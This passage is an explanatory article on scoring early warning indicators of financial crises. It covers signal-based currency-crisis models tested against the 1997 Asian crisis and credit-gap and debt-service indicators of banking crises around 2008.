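# How well published lists of warning signs have predicted crises

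## How the record of a list of warning signs is scored

An early warning list is a set of observable signs that, according to its publisher, tend to appear before some kind of crisis. Economists have published lists for currency collapses, banking crises and recessions. Intelligence services keep them for military attacks, political scientists for state failure and mass killing, and researchers have more recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence. Each sign, such as a fast rise in lending or a fall in a country's foreign reserves, is called an *indicator*. Governments, banks and investors consult the lists because a year's notice of a crisis could be very valuable.

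Almost every crisis is preceded by the signs on some list. Whether that list deserves credit depends on how often the same signs appeared when no crisis followed, and on whether its author chose them before or after the event.

### Kinds of list

A statistical list sets a numerical *threshold* for every indicator. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998) established this approach in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, with indicators such as exports and the exchange rate's distance from its trend. A reading beyond the threshold is an *alarm* that a currency crisis may come within the following 24 months. Berg and Pattillo (1999) rebuilt the system to test it in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, and they explain that its thresholds are percentiles, so the actual figure can differ between countries. With a threshold of 80 for credit growth, the alarm sounds whenever a country's credit growth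 is in the top fifth of that country's own history.

An expert checklist names the signs an experienced analyst would look for, often with no number attached. It can therefore include signs that data series capture badly, such as poor banking supervision or political instability. But somebody has to judge whether each sign was present, and a judge who already knows the outcome may score the checklist too generously.

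A staged story puts the signs in order, so that each one implies the next is near. This *sequencing claim* has to be tested separately, because all the signs may appear but in the wrong order. Checklists and staged stories seldom include thresholds or a deadline, so the scorer has to choose both, and the score depends partly on how strict those choices are.

### The four cells

Once a list gives a yes-or-no alarm, every period in the record (usually one month or one quarter in one country) falls into one of four cells.

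| | Crisis within the set time | No crisis within the set time |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| **No alarm** | C: missed crisis | D: correct silence |

All the common measures are calculated from these four counts. The table below shows them for two cases. The first is a made-up year of daily rain forecasts from the verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. The second uses real data from Berg and Pattillo's test of the 1998 currency system on 460 monthly readings from May 1995 onward, with an alarm wherever the estimated chance of a crisis passed 25%.

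| Measure | Formula | Rain forecasts | Currency system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | A, B, C, D | 82, 38, 23, 222 | 31, 52, 91, 286 |
| Hit rate | A / (A + C) | 78% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | B / (B + D) | 15% | 15% |
| False share of alarms | B / (A + B) | 32% | 63% |
| Base rate | (A + C) / all | 29% | 27% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | false-alarm rate / hit rate | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Share of calls correct | (A + D) / all | 83% | 69% |

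Both systems have a false-alarm rate of 15%, but about one in three rain alarms was false, compared with nearly two in three currency alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the system gave an alarm. The share of alarms that were false also depends on how common crises are and how many the system caught, because its denominator includes the correct alarms.

Writers often confuse the share of warnings that were false with the share of quiet periods that had a false warning. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a notice by meteorologists who had made this mistake themselves, reports that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals used the terms for these measures inconsistently with the accepted definitions. *False alarms and close calls* gives the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 76%, which is a share of warnings. As a share of quiet days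 or places, the figure would be tiny. The same confusion appears in the literature on crises. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* gives the 1998 system a "false alarm rate" of 63% and a hit rate of 41%. If the 63% were a share of quiet periods, the alarm would have sounded more often in quiet times than before crises, so it must be a share of alarms.

The bottom row of the table, the share of readings that were right, is misleading. The system was right in 69% of the currency readings, but one that never raised an alarm would have been right in 73% of them. CAWCR warns that this measure depends heavily on the most common outcome, which for rare events is that nothing happens.

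A noise-to-signal ratio below 1 means that alarms are more frequent before crises than in quiet times, so the indicator carries some information. Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2009), in *Early Warning Systems*, divide the number of false alarms by the number of hits instead of dividing the rates. For the currency counts, their method gives 52/31, or 1.7, compared with 0.61 in the table, so a reader who applied the usual cut-off of 1 would discard an informative system.

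### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but can miss more crises. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 article by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, shows this with Britain's *credit-to-GDP gap*, the amount by which credit relative to the economy exceeds its long-run trend. With the threshold at 9 percentage points, the gap gave an alarm before both British crises in the data, in 1991 and 2007, along with some false alarms. A higher threshold removes some of the false alarms, but above 11.5 points it also misses the 2007 crisis, and the hit rate drops from 100% to 50%. No value in between is possible with only two crises, which shows how little evidence any single country provides.

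The right threshold for issuing a warning depends on whether a missed event or a false alarm does more harm. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where a forecaster may sensibly warn too often because a missed fog is so dangerous. Aldasoro and colleagues do not know what policymakers would prefer, so they assume policymakers want the lowest noise-to-signal ratio that still catches at least two thirds of crises.

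Aldasoro and colleagues also count a crisis in the BIS article as predicted if the indicator crossed its threshold at any time in the preceding three years, while Berg and Pattillo score each month separately. An indicator that crossed its threshold in only one of the twelve quarters before each crisis would have a hit rate of 100% by the BIS method and 8% if each quarter were scored separately. The 80% that Aldasoro and colleagues report for the credit gap is therefore not comparable with the 25% in the table above.

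Because the choice of threshold is subjective, researchers often want a score that does not depend on it, and they usually use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) traces the technique to the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War. A useless indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate rise at the same pace, so its curve is a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect indicator can catch every crisis with no false alarms, and it scores 1. An indicator that falls before crises scores below 0.5. Candelon and colleagues give an equivalent definition of the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen crisis observation ranks higher on the indicator than a randomly chosen quiet one. The AUC is useful for comparing indicators,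 but it does not depend on how common crises are, so it does not show how likely a crisis is when an alarm sounds.

### What an alarm means

That question needs the base rate. Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. These are realistic numbers: the BIS credit gap caught 80% of 30 crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.257, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 21%. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a crisis after an alarm, with *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

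chance of crisis after an alarm = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If an indicator raises an alarm before 80% of crises and in 20% of quiet periods, its alarms are right less often when crises are rarer. With a base rate of 20%, a crisis follows 200 of every 1,000 periods. The indicator raises an alarm in 160 of those and in 160 of the 800 quiet periods, so an alarm means a 50% chance of crisis. With a base rate of 5%, it raises an alarm in 40 of the 50 periods that a crisis follows and in 190 of the 950 quiet ones, so an alarm means only about a 17% chance.

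The base rate in real data can fall between those two. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) covers 15 rich countries, and 171 of the 1,779 quarters in its sample, just under 10%, fell in the run-up to a banking crisis. There, an alarm from the same indicator would mean about a 30% chance of a crisis. In each case the alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by four, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio.

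Even specialists can misread the noise-to-signal ratio. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a ratio of about 20% as one false crisis call for every five correct ones. Because their ratio compares rates rather than counts, that would be true only if quiet periods were as rare as pre-crisis ones. Elsewhere in the article, they give a rule of thumb that the chance of a crisis after a breach is around 50%, though this varies considerably with the sample. They also warn against reading "66% of crises had a breach before them" as "a breach means a 66% chance of crisis".

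The most common claim made for a list of warning signs is that its signs came before most crises. A sign that is nearly always present will pass that test. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, tested nine indicators on 15 emerging economies from 2011 to 2017. The inflation indicator gave an alarm in all 39 of the quarters leading up to a crisis, but also in 348 of the 364 quiet quarters.

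### Too early, or wrong

Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on the *horizon*, the period within which the crisis has to come. Reinhart and colleagues allow two years and Aldasoro and colleagues three. Boonman and colleagues count only the four quarters before a crisis. Beutel and colleagues look for crises that start between five and twelve quarters ahead, which leaves out the final year, when it may be too late for major preventive steps. A longer horizon turns some false alarms into hits and also raises the base rate, so studies with different horizons can score the same indicator quite differently. An indicator's accuracy may also change as the crisis approaches. In the BIS data the property price gap has an AUC of 0.72 eight quarters before a crisis and 0.43 in the last quarter, because by then the boom has usually begun to deflate.

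Alarms that come before the horizon opens are hard to score. Under a three-year rule, an indicator that switches on six years before a crisis and stays on is scored as three years of false alarms followed by three years of hits. The credit gap tends to behave roughly this way, signalling some five to seven years ahead. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that these signals count as wrong by the formal criteria yet still correctly identify the build-up of vulnerabilities. They may well be right about the credit gap, but the same defence could be made for any failed alarm whose crisis has not yet come, and without a deadline no alarm could be false. People also use this defence selectively. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reviews a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expert forecasters commonly excused their own failed predictions as near misses but almost never offered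 rivals the same excuse. When Tetlock adjusted the scores of the worst-performing group to allow for such defences, the gap between them and the others remained.

Some warnings may count as false alarms because they helped prevent a crisis, for example by prompting a government to raise interest rates. A warning may also bring on a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, if investors read it and pull their money out. Boonman and colleagues raise both possibilities, and Berg and Pattillo add that a warning system that worked at first might stop working once published. No formula can distinguish an averted crisis from a mistaken alarm, because that requires evidence about what the authorities did and why, which is seldom available for more than a handful of episodes.

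### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for a list is its *in-sample* fit, meaning its score on the same crises that its author used to build it. There are few crises and many candidate indicators, so a search through enough indicators will find some that match past events by luck. Choosing indicators, thresholds or example crises because they fit known events is called *hindsight selection*. Berg and Pattillo remark that claims of success in predicting crises had relied almost entirely on in-sample tests.

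Beutel and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to test a model on the data it was fitted to. They compared a logit model, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, with machine-learning methods such as the random forest, which combines many decision trees. They scored each model by its *relative usefulness*, which is 1 for a model with no errors and 0 for one no better than always or never raising the alarm. With all indicators included, the random forest scored 0.99 on the data used to fit the models, and the logit scored 0.51. On later data, the logit did better than the machine-learning methods, which often scored below 0. The machine-learning methods had enough free parameters to fit the peculiarities of the 22 crises in the sample as well as any general patterns.

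An *out-of-sample* test, on crises that played no part in building the list, is stronger evidence, but it has to be designed to limit hindsight. For a forecast dated early 2006, Beutel and colleagues generally let the model learn only from observations up to early 2003, because nobody in 2006 could yet know whether a crisis would follow the later observations. Even so, a researcher who runs the test years later knows which crises came, and normally uses statistics that government offices have since revised.

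The strongest evidence is a *real-time record*, meaning what the published list indicated before anyone knew the outcome. Boonman and colleagues show roughly how much results weaken as a test gets closer to that standard. They fitted a logit model to the years 1991 to 2010 and set the alarm at a 25% probability. In-sample, it caught 95% of the quarters before a crisis. For 2011 to 2017, it caught 77% with today's revised data and 66% with mostly the forecasts available at the time. The false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 10%. The test period included only nine crises, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even 66% is probably too high as an estimate of a real-time record, since the researchers chose the model's variables after the fact and two of them still came from revised data.

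Real-time records are scarce because someone has to run the same model and file its output for years before knowing whether its forecasts were right. In 1999, staff at the International Monetary Fund began doing this for several models of currency crisis. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) describe the results as mixed in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other long-horizon model was inconclusive, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly.

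## Currency-crisis indicators and the Asian crisis of 1997

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency so heavily that the exchange rate collapses or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. Mexico had such a crisis in December 1994, and several groups of economists then built models to predict others. The next major crisis began in Thailand in the summer of 1997 and had spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea by the end of the year.

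Ordinary forecasts gave no hint of the Asian crisis, so they were an easy benchmark for the new models to beat. *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compares the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) growth forecasts for 1998 with the outcomes. The IMF expected Indonesia's economy to grow by 6.2%, but it shrank by 13.7%. It expected Thailand's to grow by 3.5%, but it shrank by 9.4%.

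### The signals method

Reinhart and colleagues published the best-known of these models, usually called the signals method, in 1998. It works in four steps, which Berg and Pattillo describe in their test of it.

The first step is to define a crisis. For each country and month, the method combines the percentage fall in the exchange rate, *e*, with the percentage fall in foreign reserves, *r*, into one index of pressure:

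pressure = *e* + (σₑ / σᵣ) × *r*

Here σₑ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of the two series, and their ratio scales the reserves term so that both parts vary equally. A crisis is a month in which pressure exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations. Because the index includes reserves, a successful defence of the currency can count as a crisis if the central bank spends enough reserves. A defence by interest rates alone does not count, and Boonman and colleagues give Argentina in 1995 and Hong Kong in 1997 as well-known cases. They also note that one very large crisis raises the standard deviation so much that smaller ones in the same country may no longer qualify.

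The second step is to choose indicators. Reinhart and colleagues took 15 that economic theory suggested and governments published monthly. Most are measured as the percentage change over the past year.

The third step sets each indicator's threshold at the percentile, the same for every country, that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio over the 24-month horizon. The economists Furman and Stiglitz objected that measuring countries against their own past biases the method towards flagging those with calm histories, where even a small movement lands in an extreme percentile. Berg and Pattillo found no such tendency in the historical data, and the method gave low readings for Thailand and Indonesia in 1996.

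The fourth step, which Kaminsky added, combines the indicators into a single number. Each indicator in alarm adds the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio to a total, so an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 adds 4 and one with a ratio of 0.60 adds about 1.7. Kaminsky converted the total into a probability by counting how often a crisis had followed within 24 months when the total was at that level in the past. The order of the alarms does not affect the total, so the method does not rely on any claim about sequence, such as that banking crises come before currency crises.

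Berg and Pattillo recalculated the ratios twice, first for the original 20 countries and then for 23 emerging economies with data up to April 1995.

| Indicator | Original 1998 ratio | Recalculated, same 20 countries | Recalculated, 23 emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, distance from trend | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Foreign reserves | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
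| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Cash and current accounts beyond normal demand | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Export prices relative to import prices | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| Ratio of lending rate to deposit rate | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| Money multiplier (how far banks expand the money supply) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
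| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Imports | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Gap between foreign and domestic real interest rates | 0.77 | 1.97 | 1.34 |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 1.59 |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.63 |

The original paper found 12 indicators with a noise-to-signal ratio below 1. Berg and Pattillo, using the same countries and roughly the same years, found eight, and share prices went from one of the best indicators to one of the worst. This may be partly because governments had revised their statistics in the meantime and the two teams had cleaned the data separately. Berg and Pattillo also could not reproduce 14 of the original 76 crisis dates. The exchange rate, reserves and exports performed well in every version, so those are the most reliable results, though all of these scores are in-sample.

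### What the method would have shown before the Asian crisis

To test how useful the models would have been at the end of 1996, Berg and Pattillo estimated the signals method on data up to April 1995, the last month whose 24-month outcome was known before the Thai crisis. They then applied the fixed thresholds to 23 countries over the following 20 months and compared the alarms with the crises that occurred by the end of 1997. They counted an alarm when the estimated chance of a crisis passed a cutoff, and tried cutoffs of 25% and 50%.

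| | 25% cutoff, in-sample | 25% cutoff, out-of-sample | 50% cutoff, in-sample | 50% cutoff, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of pre-crisis months) | 41% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| False share of alarms | 63% | 63% | 44% | 17% |
| Chance of crisis after an alarm | 37% | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Chance of crisis without an alarm | 13% | 24% | 17% | 26% |

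At the 50% cutoff, the method gave six alarms in 460 readings. Five were right, but it gave no alarm in 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

The method was less accurate out-of-sample, although 63% of its alarms at the 25% cutoff were false, the same share as in-sample. Crises were more common in the later period, when 27% of readings came before one, compared with 18% in the earlier data. An equally accurate method would therefore have had a smaller share of false alarms. The likelihood ratio, which does not depend on how common crises are, fell from about 2.7 to about 1.7. In the later period, the chance of a crisis was 37% after an alarm and 24% without one.

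Berg and Pattillo calculated that uninformative alarms would have a 1.4% probability of producing results this good. That figure is probably too low, because their test treats each month as a separate piece of evidence even though a single crisis makes all of the preceding 24 months count as pre-crisis. With 20 months per country, the 122 pre-crisis readings could have come from as few as seven countries.

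The results for individual countries are worse than the averages. During 1996 the estimated chance of a crisis stayed below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia. It was generally above 20% in Malaysia, and it was above 30% in South Korea only in the first half of the year. The countries consistently above 30% were Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis in 1997 by the method's definition. Both alarms look more accurate in retrospect, because GAO lists the Philippines among the countries hit by the Asian crisis and Brazil devalued in January 1999, though that was too late to fall within the 24-month horizon of nearly all the 1996 alarms.

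### The other two models

Berg and Pattillo tested two more models, both published in 1996. Frankel and Rose had fitted a formula to annual data from more than 100 developing countries, mainly to see whether the kind of foreign capital a country received affected its chance of a currency crash. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% in the currency within a year that was also at least 10 percentage points worse than the previous year's change. By that definition, none of the Asian countries crashed in 1997, because the falls came late in the year and barely affected the annual figures.

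Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had asked why Mexico's crisis spread to some emerging markets but not others. They concluded that investors attacked countries with an overvalued currency or a lending boom only if reserves were low and the economy was otherwise weak. Their equation explained 69% of the variation in how hard the crisis hit, but it had seven coefficients for only 20 countries. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the share fell to 44% and several of the coefficients changed substantially.

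Since the three models define a crisis differently, Berg and Pattillo compared them using rankings. For each model, they ranked countries by the danger it showed before 1997 and by how badly their currencies did that year. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

- For the signals method the correlation was 0.54, and its readings explained 28% of the variation in the actual ranking. This is very unlikely to be luck.
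- For Frankel and Rose's model it was 0.33, on just 13 countries, which could easily be chance.
- For the model by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco it was 0.11. The best of several variants reached 0.23, which was also statistically insignificant.

The comparison is a little unfair to the other models, as only the signals method was built for forecasting. In 1998 Tornell published a slightly altered version of the failed third model. When fitted to the 1994–95 crisis alone, the new version ranked the victims of 1997 about as well as the signals method did. Berg and Pattillo noted that minor changes had made the difference between success and failure. Tornell had made those changes after seeing the 1997 results, a form of hindsight selection that can happen without bad faith. When the economists Bussière and Mulder tried the new version on the crises of 1998, it did poorly.

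Berg and Pattillo also risked hindsight bias when they added the current account balance and the level of broad money relative to reserves to the signals method. The additions raised the hit rate at the 25% cutoff to 32% and the rank correlation to 0.60. Economists had regarded both variables as danger signs well before 1997, so they were plausible choices, but Berg and Pattillo chose them knowing how 1997 turned out. Their answer to whether crises are predictable was "yes, but not very well".

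Other researchers judged the signals method more favorably. Kaminsky (2000) studied 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian ones were not a new type, because they too struck economies already in distress. Edison, at the US Federal Reserve, extended the method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the 1997–98 crises fairly well, though with several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists these weaknesses as frequent false alarms and an inability to predict timing. Kaminsky's and Edison's studies both came out after the crisis, so they are weaker evidence than a record of forecasts made in advance.

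### Running the models live

The IMF ran two of the models it tracked from 1999 in-house, and GAO describes both. One was the signals method. The other, built by the IMF's Developing Country Studies Division, estimated the chance of a crisis within 24 months from five variables: overvaluation, the current account, reserve losses, export growth and short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. Economists had focused on the last variable mainly after the Asian crisis, so the model already included that crisis's main lesson.

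Berg and colleagues found that only one long-horizon model did well, partly because it beat credit ratings. That is weak evidence of the model's skill, because the rating agencies were so late to warn about Asia. According to Berg and Pattillo, Moody's first warning on any of the crisis countries was a negative outlook for Thailand in February 1997, and it did not downgrade the others until the middle of that year or later.

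GAO reviewed the IMF's models in 2003, relying on the IMF's internal assessments. About 80% of the alarms were false. A crisis followed the other 20%, compared with about 9% of cases without an alarm. The models gave reasonable warning of Turkey's crisis of 2001 but missed Argentina's. The alarm thresholds were low, at 15% for the signals method and 23% for the other model.

Anne Krueger, then the IMF's second-in-command, replied that low thresholds were deliberate. The IMF used the models to pick out countries for closer study, so it preferred many false alarms to a missed crisis. Krueger also argued that the IMF could not responsibly forecast a crisis in its published outlook, because the forecast might cause one. GAO answered that the IMF's own internal review had found too many false alarms.

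The private short-horizon models did poorly in the same tracking. The IMF's transcript of *Anticipating Crises* (2001), a public forum, describes a model of this kind in detail. Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank presented the bank's "Alarm Clock", which estimated the chance of a large fall in each of 19 emerging-market currencies over the next month. The bank had published its forecasts since January 2000. For falls of 10% or more, it had given 48 alarms in 369 country-months. Only six such falls had occurred, so at least 42 of the alarms were false.

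Garber's spoken account of the errors was confused, but the two rates he gave, 67% and 13%, fit only one set of counts, with two falls caught, four missed and 46 false alarms. Those counts give a hit rate of 33% and a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. That is better than the signals method's out-of-sample result, although six events are far too few to be sure. Yet only 4% of the alarms were right, mostly because the forecast horizon was a single month. A currency can look fragile for years, and a 10% fall in any given month is so rare that even a moderately good indicator will produce mostly false alarms.

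Garber was nevertheless satisfied, because the bank chose its thresholds to maximise trading profit, and the simulated profit after January 2000 was about the same as in the data used to build the model. Staying out of a currency for a month costs a trader little, while being caught in a collapse costs a lot. A trader can therefore do well with alarms that are nearly always false, but a government that raised interest rates at every alarm could not.

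At the same forum Kristin Forbes, an economist at MIT and the US Treasury, compared the Deutsche Bank model with those of Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston on 16 countries from January to October 2001. The three models did not all pick the same country as the most vulnerable in any month. The only countries that all three placed among their four riskiest were Poland in February and March, Turkey in April and Argentina in July. Some of the models' scores were weakly correlated in April, at 0.25 to 0.36, but every correlation was negative in May. The models used many of the same variables, and Forbes found it hard to explain why they disagreed so much.

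All three models did show a fall in average vulnerability between August and October 2001, a period that included the attacks of September 11. Argentina's average score also improved, shortly before its currency collapsed. Forbes explained that the models predicted falls in exchange rates, and many currencies had just fallen, so a further fall seemed less likely. Such predictions mattered more to currency traders than to policymakers, who, Forbes argued, needed warning of countries unable to pay their debts. A modest fall in the exchange rate can also be healthy for a country with a floating currency.

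The signals method also loses accuracy with real-time data. In an earlier version of their study, on eight Latin American and eastern European countries for 2010–2014, Boonman and colleagues found that it weakened in the same way as the logit model. To show how far statistics can move, they cite a series whose 2012 value forecasters had put at 4.5 a year ahead. The first official figure was −2.3, and after two revisions it was −6.9. Anyone relying on the early number could have missed an alarm that is obvious in the final data.

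### Ranking countries instead of predicting crises

Defenders of these models usually argue that the models can show which countries are most at risk, even if they cannot predict when a crisis will come. An IMF pamphlet makes this case and adds that a fixed method is less likely to be affected by preconceptions about particular countries. At the 2001 forum, Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's work on the models, compared using them to taking a patient's temperature. He gave the example of Korea, which analysts considered a success story but which a mechanical reading of the figures would have shown to be vulnerable.

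The signals method did well on Korea, which it ranked fourth of 23 countries in 1996 and whose currency came under the second-heaviest pressure in 1997. The six countries with the highest readings were the Philippines, Brazil, Zimbabwe, Korea, Taiwan and South Africa. Three of these, Korea, Zimbabwe and Taiwan, were among the six worst hit, whereas picking six countries at random would typically have found one or two. The method would have helped IMF staff decide where to send teams first, though the gain was modest.

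The same ranking put Thailand 16th and Indonesia 18th, although they were the worst and third-worst hit. A team following it would have visited South Africa but not Thailand, where the crisis started. Adding Berg and Pattillo's two extra variables raises Thailand to 7th and Indonesia to 11th, but they built that version after the crisis. The 2001 comparison also weakens the case for ranking. The three models did not put the same countries in the riskiest quarter, so they could not all have been ranking them usefully, and a user could not have known in advance which one to trust.

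The signals method's success in 1997 came mostly from the countries it ranked safest. Six of the eight safest-ranked countries (India, Sri Lanka, Chile, Bolivia, Uruguay and Israel) ended the year among the nine least affected, but the other two, Thailand and Indonesia, did not.

Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000), in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, tried to develop a method for identifying safe countries. They looked for levels of each indicator beyond which no crisis had ever happened. For example, if no country with reserves above three times its short-term debt had ever had a crash in the following year, they would class every country above that line as safe. They applied these rules to 31 emerging markets from 1985 to 1998, using a currency fall of more than 10% in a month as the main test of a crash. Under these rules, they classed 47% of the quiet months as safe or nearly so, with an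 estimated risk of a crash below 1% over the next year.

Osband and Van Rijckeghem's method could save much work, since nobody would need to look closely at the countries it rates as safe. Its lack of errors on the original data is not evidence that it works, because the rules were set so that no country rated safe had gone on to have a crisis. But the method also held up on industrial countries and on Brazil's 1999 devaluation, which were left out when the rules were set. Osband and Van Rijckeghem accept, however, that a crisis will one day strike a country with better figures than any country hit before, and a user who had stopped watching that country would get no warning.

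## Credit-boom indicators before and after the banking crisis of 2008

The best indicators in the currency-crisis models of the 1990s measured a country's dealings with the rest of the world, such as its foreign reserves and exchange rate, while the main indicators of banking crises measure borrowing at home. A banking crisis occurs when losses or mass withdrawals threaten so many banks that the government has to intervene. Economists at the BIS proposed in 2002 that unusually fast growth in lending is a warning sign of such crises, and five years later a crisis that began in the United States and Britain tested the idea.

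### Why lending booms should come before crises

The theory goes back to the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, who described financial expansions that feed on themselves. Confident lenders lend more, and borrowers spend part of the money on houses and shares. Prices rise, raising the value of the collateral behind existing loans, so banks feel safe lending still more. Lending standards slip. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, cite an estimate that American mortgages went from 70–80% of a home's appraised value to 90–100%. At that level, even a small fall in house prices leaves the borrower owing more than the home is worth. Once prices stop rising or interest rates go up, many borrowers get into trouble at the same time, and banks take losses on a large part of their loans.

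Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, argued that a dangerous credit boom can develop while inflation is low. Low and stable inflation is generally good for the financial system, but it also makes excess demand more likely to show up first in credit and asset prices, so a central bank that watched only consumer prices could miss it. Borio and Lowe accepted that dangerous booms are hard to recognise at the time, but offered evidence that sustained rapid credit growth combined with large rises in asset prices makes financial instability more likely.

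Their paper was also the first to propose the credit gap, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. To calculate it, economists divide the total credit owed by households and non-financial firms by GDP and subtract a slow-moving trend. If the ratio is *y* and the trend is *τ*, the usual method (the Hodrick-Prescott filter) picks the trend that minimises

Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + λ Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]²

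The first sum penalises a trend that departs from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. The BIS sets λ at 400,000, so high that the trend hardly bends. Lending can then grow steadily for decades, as it does when a poor country develops a banking system, without opening much of a gap. The BIS also recalculates the trend every quarter using only past data, to reflect what an official could have known at the time.

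The credit-to-GDP ratio rises when GDP falls, so the gap between the ratio and its trend can widen in a recession without any new lending. After a bust, credit can stay far below its old trend for years. Spain's gap was −50.7 percentage points in June 2017, so a new Spanish boom could have run for a long time before the indicator detected it.

The *debt service ratio* is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, and the BIS compares it with the country's average over the previous 20 years. Most countries do not publish repayment figures, so the BIS estimates them from interest rates, loan maturities and the stock of debt. Because the ratio includes interest, it can rise when higher rates make debt a burden, even if the debt built up too slowly to open a credit gap. It also tends to peak later than the credit gap. In the data of Aldasoro and colleagues, its AUC is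 0.84 one quarter before a crisis and 0.69 twelve quarters before, while the credit gap's stays between 0.75 and 0.81 throughout. With so few crises, the difference is not statistically significant.

### How the indicators fit past crises

The 2018 article tested four debt indicators, alone and combined with property prices. The household version of the debt service ratio counts only household debts. The cross-border indicator is the three-year growth in foreign banks' claims on a country relative to its GDP.

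| Indicator | Threshold alone | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Threshold with property prices | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt service ratio | 1.4 points | 68% | 0.19 | 0.5 points | 69% | 0.12 |
| Total debt service ratio | 1.8 points | 68% | 0.22 | 0.4 points | 67% | 0.12 |
| Credit gap | 9 points | 80% | 0.26 | 4 points | 68% | 0.21 |
| Cross-border claims | 34% | 72% | 0.27 | 19% | 70% | 0.19 |

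The combined version follows the 2002 idea that credit and asset-price booms are most dangerous together. It gives an alarm only if the debt indicator passes its threshold and property prices were at least about 11% above trend at some point in the preceding three years. The rule looks back because property prices usually weaken before a crisis, so requiring both booms at once would switch off the alarm just when it was needed. Combining the two indicators cuts the noise considerably. However, economists learned about this weakening from much the same crises they then used to test the rule, so some of the improvement may come from hindsight.

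The hit rates also leave out crises that came from abroad, and Aldasoro and colleagues put Switzerland's 2008 crisis in that group. This exclusion is reasonable if the question is whether domestic booms end in crises. But a Swiss official in 2006 could not have known that the coming crisis would start abroad, and for that official the lack of a warning from the indicator would have been a miss.

These results are in-sample. The evidence from 2008 is somewhat better. In 2009 Borio and Drehmann updated the 2002 indicators and reported that they had performed well out of sample on the crisis then under way. The basic idea had been in print since 2002, which limits the role of hindsight. But one of the indicators' inventors did the scoring after the crisis had begun, so it falls short of a real-time record. Because 2008 accounts for 12 of the 19 crises for which all four indicators exist, Aldasoro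 and colleagues also checked that their results did not depend on it alone. The household debt service ratio had passed its threshold before four of the six crises that preceded 2000. That is encouraging, but with only six cases the count could easily have been three or five.

More elaborate methods have not clearly improved on simple indicators. The BIS keeps its indicators simple partly to avoid overfitting, and machine-learning methods did poorly on later data in a test by Beutel and colleagues, which supports that choice. Complex models might do better with a much longer history of crises.

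Regulators soon adopted the credit gap. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared possible triggers for making banks hold extra capital in good times and found that the gap performed best. The post-crisis international rules known as Basel III use it as a guide, with the extra capital at its maximum once the gap passes 10 percentage points. For deciding when banks may use up that capital, Drehmann and colleagues preferred indicators that react as distress arrives, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

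### Explaining which countries suffered in 2008

Rose and Spiegel had an easier task than an early warning system does, because they took the 2008 crisis as given and asked only why it hurt some countries more than others. They considered more than sixty possible causes, all dating from 2006 or earlier, in a sample of 107 countries.

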